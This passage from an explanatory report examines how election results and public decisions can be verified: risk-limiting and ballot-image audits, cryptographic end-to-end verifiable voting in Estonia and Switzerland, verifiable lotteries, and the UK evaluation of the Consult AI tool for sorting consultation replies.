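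In the closest races, ballot polling saves no work over a full count. In the 2020 presidential election, about 12,000 votes out of 5 million separated the candidates in Georgia, so the sample would have exceeded a million ballots on average. Officials decided that finding the selected ballots would be more work than counting all of them, so they did a full count.

Georgia and Pennsylvania now use a third method, batch comparison. Auditors hand-count whole batches of ballots and compare each total with the machine's total for that batch. They don't need a record of each ballot, but they may have to count more than a thousand ballots for a single batch drawn.

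### The audits of 2026

Georgia's audit of the November 2026 general election was its largest so far apart from the full count in 2020. The state examined 20 contests. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that officials counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, with a 5% risk limit. They checked some ballots for more than one contest, making 1,539,171 comparisons in total, and 99.98% of these matched the machine count. In the May primary audit, they had counted 706 batches for only two contests.

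In November, Pennsylvania audited only the race for governor. Counties had until 19 November to finish the audit and until 23 November to certify their results. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report* records that in an earlier audit, counties checked 55 batches for the state treasurer's race and found seven discrepancies, none larger than two votes.

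Colorado compares individual ballots with their records. KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026) reports that the state certified its November results on the 27th, after a bipartisan audit verified them. The Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2025) reports that the 2025 audit covered a statewide contest and another contest in every county that uses voting machines, and took two days from the public draw of the random seed to completion. The department has audited every statewide election since 2017 and says it has never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction.

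In the same month, Texas held its first statewide risk-limiting audit, on a US Senate race that the Democrat had won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). At that margin, ballot polling with a 5% risk limit would need only about 400 ballots.

An audit limits the risk only for the contests that officials choose to check. In Pennsylvania's 41st House District, the Democrat led by 28 votes (Walker, 2026, *Razor-close Pennsylvania state House election may be heading to a recount*). The statewide audit covered only the governor's race, so voters in the district had to petition for a recount.

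The choice of contest can also look self-serving. In 2022, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, chose to audit his own re-election, which had the widest margin of any statewide race at 9.3 points. He declined to audit the much closer US Senate race, which was going to a runoff, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2022). A Georgia law of June 2026, Senate Bill 3EX, gives the secretary less discretion. It requires counties to audit the races for the main federal and state offices, and five elected officials choose one more contest by majority vote.

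### When a sample goes badly

A statistician's definition of a risk-limiting audit and the one used by the Rhode Island Board of Elections both include the full hand count. Under the Rhode Island definition, the audit must have a large, predetermined chance of requiring a full count whenever that count would show a different winner. State laws are often less clear about what happens after a sample that doesn't support the reported result.

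Under Georgia's audit rule, an audit ends only when officials have counted the selected ballots and met the risk limit. If the sample does not meet the limit, they must keep counting, if necessary until they have counted every ballot. But the statute does not specify whether the hand count then becomes the official result. Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws* calls this unclear and notes that the 2020 hand count, which confirmed the winner, did not replace the reported totals.

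The wording of Georgia's statute adds to the doubt. FindLaw's copy defines the risk limit as the largest probability that a wrong outcome "is not detected or corrected", while Rhode Island's statute has "detected and corrected". A lawyer could argue that an audit in Georgia satisfies the statute once it detects the wrong winner, even if nobody corrects the result.

Under Senate Bill 3EX, a close result has a clearer legal consequence than a failed audit. If the race for governor or one of seven other state offices appears first or second on the ballot and the margin is within 0.5%, the secretary of state must order a hand recount of every ballot, and its totals become official. An earlier version of the bill would have required hand counts of the top two races regardless of the margin. Opponents objected that hand counts are slower, costlier and less accurate than machine counts, according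 to WABE's *Georgia legislature closes out special session with bill to delay ban* (2026).

Pennsylvania law requires a weaker check, in which each county recounts 2% of its ballots or 2,000 ballots, whichever is fewer, no matter how close the race is. The Department of State added the risk-limiting audit. Its *2026 Primary Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2026) lists steps that end with a report from Arlo on whether the outcome is correct. The steps don't include a full hand count after a sample that doesn't support the reported outcome, or a procedure for changing the result.

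Colorado has the firmest rule of the three. Its election regulations require officials to keep drawing ballots until they meet the risk limit or have counted all of them by hand. The audit also takes place before the county canvass boards approve their totals, so a board could learn of a wrong count before making it official.

### What pictures of ballots can show

Georgia also checks every ballot in every contest. Its scanners save an image of each paper ballot along with a record of the votes. The state hired the company Enhanced Voting to run its own software on the images and compare the results with the scanners' records.

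Most Georgians vote on a touchscreen, called a ballot-marking device, which prints their choices as text and in a QR code. Voters can read the text, but the scanner counts the QR code. Enhanced Voting's software reads only the text, so it would detect a QR code that recorded a vote for someone else. For ballots marked by hand, the software looks for filled ovals, and county staff review the unclear cases.

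After the May 2026 primary, the company analysed all 2,081,900 ballot cards and found 159 discrepancies, none of which changed the outcome of any of the 1,785 contests, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). A risk-limiting audit of two races would have missed a programming error in a school board election, but the image audit could catch it. In November 2025, the software found one ballot in Hall County whose text did not match the scanner's record. The county rescanned the ballot's batch and certified new totals, as Wilson, Musick and colleagues report in *Ballot Image Audit Report* (2025).

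However, the company has to trust the images. A compromised scanner could save an altered image and a false record that matches it. Wilson and colleagues, who work for Enhanced Voting, acknowledge that their method relies on the counties' good faith. They also acknowledge that an auditor cannot fully verify that the images are genuine and complete, because current voting systems do not sign their data cryptographically. Officials had to check the paper ballots to resolve the Hall County discrepancy. An image audit is therefore not software-independent on its own, and Wilson and colleagues call audits of the paper ballots essential.

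Raffensperger said the May audit proved the accuracy of the machines and the counts "beyond a shadow of a doubt". The audit provides good evidence against accidental errors in reading QR codes and adding up votes, but much less evidence against tampering by an attacker who controls the scanners, so Georgia still needs people to read a random sample of the actual ballots.

### Printouts that voters may not have read

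Stark and other critics argue that even an audit of the paper cannot confirm the outcome of an election run on ballot-marking devices, because it limits only the risk that machines miscounted the printouts, and the printouts themselves may be wrong. Under a state rule, auditors rely on the printed text, so they will notice if the QR code is wrong. But if a faulty or hacked device prints the wrong name in both the text and the code, the paper, the image and the scanner's record will all match. Only a voter who read the printout and remembered her choices could have noticed the error.

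How many voters would notice is partly an empirical question. In a 2020 study led by Matthew Bernhard, then at the University of Michigan, 241 people voted in a mock election on devices that changed one choice on every printout. Without any prompting, only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Most did notice when poll workers told them to check the printout against a written list of their choices. (Bernhard later joined Enhanced Voting and is one of the authors of its report on Georgia.)

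Suppose a hacked device changed the vote on 1% of the printouts from Alice to Bob, which would move the margin by two percentage points. If 6.6% of the affected voters complained, poll workers would hear from about one voter in 1,500. Each complaint would look like the voter's own mistake, since she cannot prove what she touched. Andrew Appel, Richard DeMillo and Stark made this argument in a 2020 paper, *Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters*. Even if officials believed the complaints, they could not recover the right votes from the paper and might have to rerun the election. The devices therefore do not meet Rivest and Wack's stronger standard.

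Election officials reply that voters can check their printouts, and that the devices prevent the ambiguous marks that cause problems on hand-marked ballots. Raffensperger cites the image audit as evidence for the second point. In May 2026, the audit found 143 discrepancies among 43,833 hand-marked ballots, or about 1 in 300, and 16 among 2,038,067 ballots from the devices, or about 1 in 127,000. The November results were similar, with 14 of 204 discrepancies coming from the devices, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026).

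These figures support the claim that printed ballots are easier to read. But they don't address Stark's objection, because a printout with the wrong name on it would still count as a match. The discrepancies on hand-marked ballots are also less serious than their rate suggests. In November 2025, all 11 arose because county reviewers interpreted a voter's marks differently from the original count. People can re-examine an ambiguous oval and debate what the voter meant, but nothing on a misprinted ballot would show them that it was wrong. Raffensperger also concluded that the devices were more accurate than "hand-marked, hand-counted ballots", although the image audit compared two machine readings and involved no hand count.

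No audit has found that Georgia's devices changed votes in a real election. Stark objects that the audits' results would be much the same if they had. The critics generally accept the devices for voters whose disabilities prevent them from marking paper, and object mainly to giving the devices to everybody. In May, 98% of Georgia's ballots came from the devices.

The state is now moving towards the critics' position. A 2024 law banned the use of QR codes to count votes from July 2026, but the state had not replaced its equipment by then. Senate Bill 3EX postponed the ban to 1 January 2028, so the codes remain in use for the 2027 municipal elections, as Billard and Emerson (2026) explain for Verified Voting, an organisation that works on election technology. (CBS News gives the new date as January 2027, but the text of the Georgia General Assembly's *SB 3EX* gives 2028.) A committee must recommend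 a new system by 31 January 2027, in time for the 2028 elections.

The law requires the committee to base that system on hand-marked paper ballots. This requirement matters more than the ban on QR codes. Under the ban, scanners would have to count something voters can read, but a device could still print the wrong name. Hand-marked ballots would remove that possibility for everyone who can use a pen.

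## Proofs that voters and outsiders can check

Auditors can count hand-marked paper ballots, but online votes leave no paper record. Estonia has held binding elections over the internet since 2005, according to Valimised.ee, the country's official election site. A voter's computer could change her vote before sending it, or a server could change it afterwards. Cryptographers have therefore designed systems with end-to-end verifiability, which means they give voters and observers evidence they can check without trusting the software that runs the election.

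*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) defines three checks for electronic voting. A vote is cast as intended if the encrypted vote contains what the voter chose. It is recorded as cast if that encrypted vote appears unaltered on a public list. The votes are counted as recorded if the official totals follow from that list.

Only the voter can check that her ballot records her choice, because nobody else knows what she chose. To check that her ballot was collected, she can look for her receipt on the public list or give it to a party or newspaper to check, since it doesn't reveal her vote. Anyone can check the count. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) calls a voter's ability to check that her ballot was collected "individual verifiability" and the public's ability to check the outcome "universal verifiability."

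### Adding up votes that nobody has opened

The public list must let everyone check the count without exposing anyone's vote. Many systems use encryption that allows votes to be added while they are still encrypted. A toy version works with remainders after division by 23, so 2⁵ = 32 becomes 9. The officials choose a secret key, here 3, and publish 2³ = 8. To encrypt a vote *v*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the voter's device picks a random number *r* and computes the pair (2ʳ, 2ᵛ × 8ʳ).

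| Voter | Vote | *r* | Encrypted vote on the public list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes (1) | 4 | (16, 4) |
| Ben | No (0) | 5 | (9, 16) |
| Cleo | Yes (1) | 3 | (8, 12) |
| All three multiplied | | | (2, 9) |

Ana and Cleo both voted yes, but their encrypted votes look different because their devices picked different random numbers. Anyone can multiply the three pairs and get (2, 9). Multiplication adds the exponents, so this pair encrypts the total. The officials raise 2 to the power of their secret key, 3, and get 8. The number that gives 9 when multiplied by 8 is 4 (8 × 4 = 32, and 32 − 23 = 9). Since 4 is 2², there were two yes votes, and the officials learned this without decrypting any individual ballot. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or points on elliptic curves, because anyone could guess a key as small as 3.

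An official who held the whole key could still decrypt Ana's vote, so most systems split the key among several trustees. If Dora's share is 1 and Emil's is 2, Dora computes 2¹ = 2 and Emil computes 2² = 4. Multiplying their answers gives the 8 they need, and neither has to reveal their share.

Ana's device could still encrypt a 5 instead of a 1, giving her five votes, and the trustees could announce a false total. The system therefore requires a zero-knowledge proof from both the device and the trustees. Such a proof convinces a checker that a statement is true, such as "this vote is either 0 or 1", without revealing anything else.

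Some systems shuffle the votes instead of adding them, which suits ballots that rank candidates. A server re-encrypts every vote with fresh random numbers and publishes the re-encrypted votes in a new order. After several servers do this in turn, the trustees decrypt the votes one by one, and nobody can tell who cast which vote unless all the servers collude.

A server has to prove that it didn't replace any votes with its own. Suppose it received list A and published list B. In one of the simplest proofs, it makes another shuffled list, C, and a coin toss decides whether it must reveal how A became C or how C became B. If B contains a substituted vote, at least one of those steps is false, so the server has at least a 50% chance of being unable to answer. Over 20 rounds, each with a new list C, its chance of passing is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Observers never learn how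 A became B, because the server reveals only one of the two steps in each round.

### Challenging the voting device

Counting the votes correctly doesn't help Ana if her device encrypted "no" when she pressed "yes". She can't check for this herself because she can't read the encrypted vote. The device can't just give her the random number it used to encrypt the vote, because she could then prove to a vote buyer how she voted.

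*An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) describes a method, proposed by the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, that lets voters check whether a voting machine encrypts their choices correctly. The machine encrypts the voter's choice and prints the encrypted vote on a receipt before asking her whether to cast the vote or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal the random number it used, so that she can redo the encryption on another device. That ballot is no longer secret, so the system discards it and she starts again. She can challenge as often as she likes before casting a vote.

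Suppose Ana pressed "yes" and the machine printed (16, 2). The 16 shows that *r* was 4, and a yes vote with that number is (16, 4), so Ana can tell that the machine did not encrypt her choice. The machine could not have avoided detection by encrypting honestly only when challenged, because it printed the receipt before she decided whether to challenge it.

According to *End-to-end verifiability* (2015), the method's crucial assumption is that the device cannot confidently predict that certain voters won't challenge it. Otherwise, malware might, for example, alter votes only in the last half hour before the polls close, when people are in a hurry.

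The method also requires a lot of effort from voters. *vVote* (2014), which describes a system for the Australian state of Victoria, rejected it partly because ranking 30 candidates more than once would take too long. In vVote, people check a printed ballot form before they vote on it. A helper can do this check for them without learning how they vote, and independent observers can check extra forms.

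### How many voters need to check

Suppose a share *c* of voters check their votes, and an attacker alters *k* votes without knowing who will check. Each altered vote goes unchecked with probability 1 − *c*, so all *k* go unchecked with probability (1 − *c*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one voter sees a failed check is therefore 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ.

| Share of voters who check | 5 votes altered | 20 votes altered | 100 votes altered |
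|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |

In Estonia, the share of online voters who check their votes is close to the bottom row. *I-voting*, published by RIA, the state agency that runs the technology, reports that nearly 10% of them did so in the 2024 European Parliament election, the highest rate up to then. In the local elections of October 2025, Estonians cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, according to Valimised.ee's *Local elections 2025* (2025). If an attacker had altered 1% of the online votes, about 2,700, there would have been a 93% chance of at least one failed check even if only one online voter in a thousand had checked. At the 2024 rate, detection would have been practically certain. But a few votes can decide a council seat in a small municipality, and even at that rate an attack on five votes would more likely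 than not have gone undetected.

After voting on a computer, an Estonian voter can use her phone to scan a code on the screen. The phone then fetches her encrypted vote from the server and shows her which candidate it contains. An attacker would have to infect both devices to fool her. She checks the vote she cast, whereas Benaloh's method tests ballots that the system then discards.

The formula fails if the attacker can tell which votes nobody will check. In 2014, Drew Springall and colleagues, a team led from the University of Michigan, built a copy of the Estonian system in a laboratory and showed how malware could exploit this. To protect voters from coercion, Estonia lets them vote again and counts only the last vote. The malware waited until the voter could no longer check her vote, then used her identity card to cast a replacement. Even if every voter had checked her vote, none would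 have noticed the replacement.

The phone also shows only that the vote reached the collection server. Estonia doesn't publish a list of encrypted votes, so voters rely on appointed auditors to check what happens after that. RIA maintains that built-in controls make it impossible to delete or alter votes in the electronic ballot box. That may be true, but a public list would let people confirm it without taking the agency's word. A committee of the Estonian Academy of Sciences found no high or critical risks in the system, but the six medium risks it found included a voting protocol that needed to be easier to audit.

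In 2025, doubts about auditing led the National Electoral Committee to vote narrowly against introducing voting by mobile phone that autumn, as Baltic News' *Estonia’s mobile voting delayed by auditing concerns* (2025) reports. Phone users would get the voting program through Apple's or Google's app store, and RIA says it still has to develop a way to verify that the app is genuine.

### Swiss Post's broken proofs

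All this assumes that the proofs themselves are sound. In Switzerland in 2019, they were not.

Swiss voters check their votes against a mailed sheet that lists a different code for each possible answer. If a voter chooses "yes" and the screen shows the code printed next to "yes", the server has received a yes. Malware on her computer that sent a "no" wouldn't have the "yes" code to display. For the count, Swiss Post, the national postal company, planned to add shuffle and decryption proofs. It bought the software from the Spanish company Scytl, and in February 2019 it published the source code and invited hackers to attack the system.

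In March, the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported that a server could replace votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed. The flaw was in the commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a number before it receives its challenge and reveals that number later. In Scytl's code, the server generated the mathematical parameters for the commitments itself, and nothing stopped it from choosing parameters that would let it reveal a different number later and so fit its answers to any challenge.

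The researchers found another flaw in the decryption proof. In a real count, the prover derives its challenge from a hash of the statement it wants to prove, rather than from coin tosses, so that anyone can check the proof later. The hash has to cover the whole statement, but Scytl's code left part of it out. A dishonest operator could therefore calculate the challenge first and then choose a false statement that fitted it.

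Swiss Post replied that the shuffle flaw did not affect the version then in use in four cantons, because that version had no proofs of the count. But by the end of the month it had learned of a flaw in the individual check, which that version did include, and it withdrew the system before the votes of 19 May. That summer it abandoned the system, and the federal government shelved its plan to make online voting a regular way to vote. Swiss Post then acquired the rights to the code and developed a successor itself. It began publishing the design and code in 2021 and paid people who reported flaws. Trials resumed in three cantons in June 2023, and a fourth joined later.

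A program that checked the proofs on election day would have accepted the false ones. People outside the company found the flaws because they could read the code and knew the mathematics well enough to see what was missing.

Swiss Post still invites hackers to attack its e-voting system. In July 2026, it put a copy online, and more than twice as many hackers took part as the year before, according to Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026). None of them broke into the ballot box. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that they found no critical flaw and one high-risk issue. These results are stronger evidence of security against intruders than against insiders, because the flaws of 2019 would have helped somebody who already ran one of the servers, and attacks from outside would not have exposed them.

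### Votes that nobody could open

A system can also protect every vote from tampering and still fail to produce a result. This happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society whose members design such systems. In October and November 2025, it held an online election for three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025), using the open-source system Helios.

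Three trustees each held part of the key, and Helios needed all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's statement, which called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" that made it technically impossible to obtain the result. The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, according to NDTV. Graham Turner, writing for the news site Digit, reports that Yung resigned as trustee and that the association promised clearer written procedures.

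In the rerun, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. For example, if the key is 3, it can be the height of the line *y* = 3 + 2*x* at *x* = 0. The trustees each receive one other point on the line, with heights 5, 7 and 9 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.

The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. Under the new rule, two trustees could secretly decrypt individual votes, though they still couldn't publish a false total without forging a proof. The new rule slightly weakens secrecy but makes a result much more likely, which seems the right choice for a society's board election. For a national election, officials could appoint more trustees and require, say, five out of nine.

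Four months later, on 8 March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had the same problem with a public vote. Officials could not decrypt 2,048 online votes that Swiss citizens living abroad and voters with disabilities had cast on four national questions. A spokesman told Swissinfo (*E-voting debacle in Basel*) that the officials had tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, and none had worked.

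The early reports agree that the votes reached the ballot box and that the fault lay in the canton's access to it. IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026) reports that the three other cantons in the trial decrypted their votes without trouble, and that the Federal Chancellery suspected irregularities in how Basel had handled the sticks and did not rule out human misconduct. One security expert guessed that somebody had overlooked an expiry date on the keys. SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* reports that prosecutors opened a case on suspicion of electoral fraud, but as of March nobody had established the cause.

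Basel-Stadt learned of the problem before voting ended, but the affected voters had no remedy. One woman abroad asked for another way to vote as soon as she heard, and the canton told her it was too late. The Federal Chancellery acknowledged that the canton had violated these voters' political rights, but said the margins were too large for their votes to have changed any result. A Green member of parliament argued that an extremely close vote would have had to be repeated.

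The canton suspended online voting until the end of 2026 and ordered an outside investigation. It also put the funding of the trial from 2027 on hold, according to Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026). Before the failure, it had planned to open online voting to 30% of its electorate that summer.

### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can also show that an agency applied the rule it claims to apply. The law article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, develops this idea for rules that a government has good reason to keep secret. If a tax authority published how it selects returns for inspection, evaders would adapt, but when the rule is secret, a taxpayer can't tell whether she was selected by the rule or by an official with a grudge.

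Under their proposal, the authority first attaches a long random number to its rule and publishes a hash of the two together. The hash commits the authority to the rule without revealing it. When the authority decides a taxpayer's case, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to her data, gives that decision. She can check the proof with software of her own choosing. If a court needs to determine whether the rule is lawful, it can order the authority to reveal the rule and use the hash to confirm that it is the one the authority committed to.

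This establishes what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, which means that the authority fixed its rule before it saw the case and applied the same rule to everyone. The rule may still be wrong. If the housing agency had committed to the program that counts child maintenance as income, the tenant's €100 would have come with a valid proof.

The proof would still have helped her in a way that ordinary records might not. Once a tribunal found the rule unlawful, the agency could not have dismissed her case as a clerk's mistake, because it would have proved that it applied the same rule to everyone else with maintenance.

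### Lotteries that observers can repeat

Governments also decide some things by lot, and people can mistake a bug for bad luck, as in the New South Wales counts. In 2011, the US State Department had to cancel the results of its annual visa lottery after a faulty program drew about 90% of the winners from the first two days of applications. Kroll and colleagues use this lottery as an example.

In a verifiable lottery, the department first commits to the list of applicants and to a secret number. Somebody then rolls dice in public, as state employees did for Pennsylvania's audit. The program combines the two numbers to pick the winners, and the department reveals its secret number so that anyone can repeat the draw. The department can't steer the result because it fixed its number before the dice were rolled, and someone using loaded dice can't steer it without knowing the secret number.

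The OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, drew lots to decide which seats on its advisory committees would come up for election in 2026. OpenSSL Corporation (2026) says it combined random numbers from several devices, including some belonging to committee members, and published all the inputs and the code. Observers can run the code to confirm that those inputs produce that selection of seats. To be sure that nobody tried several sets of inputs and published the one they preferred, observers would also need to know that the contributors had fixed their numbers in advance.

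Drawing a citizens' assembly is harder, because its members should resemble the population and the volunteers usually don't. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for an assembly with ten seats for each group. Each graduate then has a 12.5% chance of a seat, and each non-graduate 50%. With quotas for age, sex, region and education all at once, nobody can work out the chances by hand. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz, Anupam Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that finds many possible assemblies meeting all the quotas and picks one at random, with probabilities that make the volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow.

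Spectators at such a draw would see only a computer printing names. In the method described in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), by Flanigan, Gregory Kehne and Ariel Procaccia, the computer instead produces a numbered list of, say, 1,000 complete panels. The organisers then choose one by drawing a three-digit number in public with lottery balls, so each panel has the same chance. In the example above, a graduate should be on about 125 of the 1,000 panels. Observers can count how many panels each volunteer is on and check each panel against the quotas, using code numbers in place of names. In tests on data from real assemblies, the method reduced fairness only slightly. Observers can't tell from this method whether the organisers sent the original invitations to a fair sample of the public.

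### What a valid proof leaves open

Elections have a similar weak point, since a proof of the count doesn't show that the votes on the list are genuine. An operator could add a thousand encrypted votes in the names of people who stayed at home and still prove that it had counted everything correctly. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) treats the exclusion of ineligible votes as a separate property, eligibility verifiability. If the list named the voters, abstainers could spot votes cast in their names, but everyone could see who had abstained.

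Someone who votes at home may also have a coercer watching the screen. Cryptographers call a system receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone else how they voted, but that doesn't help when the coercer can see the vote being cast. Estonia therefore lets people vote again later. Figures in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) show that about 4.5% of those who voted in the 2021 local elections did so more than once. Voting again doesn't help if the coercer stays until the polls close. The paper argues that the voter then needs a secret she agreed with the authorities beforehand, such as a false password that makes the system ignore her vote. OSCE ODIHR, the election-observation office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, has recommended that Estonia audit its elections for signs of group voting, such as a series of votes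 from the same device.

An infected computer can also reveal a vote to an attacker without changing it. Every check would still succeed, because the correct vote would be on the list and in the count.

The encryption could also be broken. In December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, though the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the government had not said which methods were affected, so the public can't tell whether any voting system uses them. Breaking the encryption could let someone forge proofs in future elections. It could also expose past votes, because anyone may have kept a copy of the public list.

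A proof that a system followed its specification does not correct errors in the specification. If New South Wales had proved that its count in Griffith followed the program exactly, the proof would have confirmed Rina Mercuri's defeat despite the error in the program.

When a check fails, someone has to decide what to do, often with little evidence. If 27,000 Estonians check their votes and one in a thousand misremembers whom she chose or misreads the screen, officials will receive 27 mistaken complaints in an honest election. An attack on 100 votes would add about ten real complaints, which officials couldn't distinguish from the mistaken ones. Complaints about ballot-marking devices present the same problem. vVote's designers took this problem into account. If a check of a vVote ballot form produces an invalid proof, the proof is itself evidence, and if the machine doesn't complete the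 check, other people can witness that.

Estonian observers have had to go to court over how officials run online voting. The Council of Europe's *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025) called the October 2025 elections, including the online part, well organised and transparent. Estonia's Supreme Court nevertheless upheld several complaints from observers in full or in part. Some concerned a meeting the National Electoral Committee held by email, and others concerned how the electoral office conducted the online vote. Observers had complained about how the office created the encryption keys, ran the trial vote and counted the online votes.

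OSCE ODIHR wants Estonian law to set clear and objective criteria for when the electoral committee should refuse to start online voting, suspend it or end it. Without them, the committee would have to decide during an election how many failed checks justify taking one of these steps.

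## Checking AI systems that summarise public views or follow public rules

There is no single correct summary of 50,000 letters about water companies, whereas an election has a correct tally even when officials dispute it. Two careful readers may file the same letter under different headings, and a third couldn't prove either of them wrong. People can disagree in the same way about whether a chatbot has followed a principle.

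A company that supplies an AI model over the internet may update it between an auditor's test and the operator's next use. Even an unchanged model may sort the same reply differently on two runs, because these models usually choose their output partly at random. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list the lack of standard tools and metrics among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

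### How Consult sorts replies

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 replies. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the government, built a tool called Consult to analyse the replies.

For each question in a consultation, Consult groups the replies by topic and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit the list and sign it off. A large language model then assigns each reply to the themes it mentions. In the evaluations, officials compared replies with their assigned themes and ticked or unticked boxes where they disagreed. Finally, a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

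The list of themes acts as the specification, since a view that isn't on it can't be counted. Officials have a lot of influence over this list. In the consultation on Pathways to Work, a plan to reform disability benefits, they could add, change, split or combine themes. According to the UK government's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation*, they sometimes picked out less common themes they considered particularly important. This can preserve a minority view that the software would have merged into another theme, but it also lets the department decide which objections to its own plan are listed separately. If departments published Consult's first list beside the final one, outsiders could see which of the original themes were missing.

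Consult's first live test was a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, which received replies from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in *Consult Evaluation* that the officials found signing off the themes exhausting and later thought they should have changed fewer of them.

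The Scottish test also exposed a weakness in the second step. Consult could label a reply "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list, but did so only 47 times. The officials used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where they added it, they also removed the label "No Reason Given", which means Consult had often recorded no reason where an official could see one. The officials had used some of the 793 labels by mistake, and they later felt that Consult's original long list had covered most of the rest. But Consult rarely flagged gaps in the list, so officials can't rely on it to find missing themes.

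### Agreement with people

The evaluations measure agreement with a score called F1. Suppose Consult gives a reply themes A and B, and an official decides that it should have A, B and C. All of Consult's themes were right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × ⅔ / (1 + ⅔) = 0.8.

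The evaluators average this over all replies that have at least one theme. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Consultation | Who checked | Consult against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 6 officials | 0.76 | 0.81, from an earlier consultation |
| Independent Water Commission | 2 groups of experts | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Pathways to Work | 125 reviewers | 0.816 | 0.710 |

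The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest test, which was for Pathways to Work. In the first phase, two people independently checked Consult's labels on 1,000 replies to each of 17 questions. The two gave identical labels 65% of the time. In the second phase, one person checked up to 5,000 replies per question, or 70,738 in total, and left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of them. The department had decided to accept Consult if it agreed with people at least as often as they agreed with each other, and it passed.

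That test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the reviewers all started from Consult's labels. Suppose Consult assigns labels A and B, then one reviewer adds C and another deletes B. Consult's F1 is 0.8 against the first reviewer and 0.67 against the second, but the reviewers score only 0.5 against each other. The two scores for Pathways to Work also come from different phases, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between them.

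People may also accept a suggestion they wouldn't have thought of themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 paid annotators label quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model tended to adopt them, which changed how often each label appeared. When the researchers graded the model against these annotators' labels, its score rose significantly. The suggestions made the annotators more confident but not faster. Policy officials who know the subject may resist suggestions better than these crowdworkers did.

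Some evidence suggests that Consult's reviewers did resist being swayed by its answers. The Incubator ran a separate test on replies sent through a campaign website. In the first phase, Consult scored only 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with a single reviewer for each reply, it scored 0.86. The Incubator found the results encouraging but did not explain the increase. A clearer test would have some officials label replies without seeing Consult's answers and would compare both phases on the same replies.

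The water commission's headline comparison overstates Consult's advantage over the experts. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. But Consult could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and still favour Consult, though by much less.

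### Rankings and minority views

The evaluators argue that officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts. In Scotland, themes moved by about one place in the rankings on average when officials corrected the labels, but in two of the six questions one theme moved five places. On the second question, Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times. After the officials' corrections, B led by 329 to 250, which would have changed the answer given to a minister who asked for the public's main concern. Makinson and colleagues describe the top three as unchanged, but although it contained the same themes, their order changed.

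For Pathways to Work, themes moved half a place in the ranking on average and never more than three places. But the Incubator left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies to a question, because small changes in how often a rare theme appears can move it many places. With 5,000 replies, a view held by 249 people would be left out. The government's response lists the top ten themes for most questions. These omissions matter little to a department that wants to know what most people think, but a consultation may also be meant to find the one group that a policy would harm by accident.

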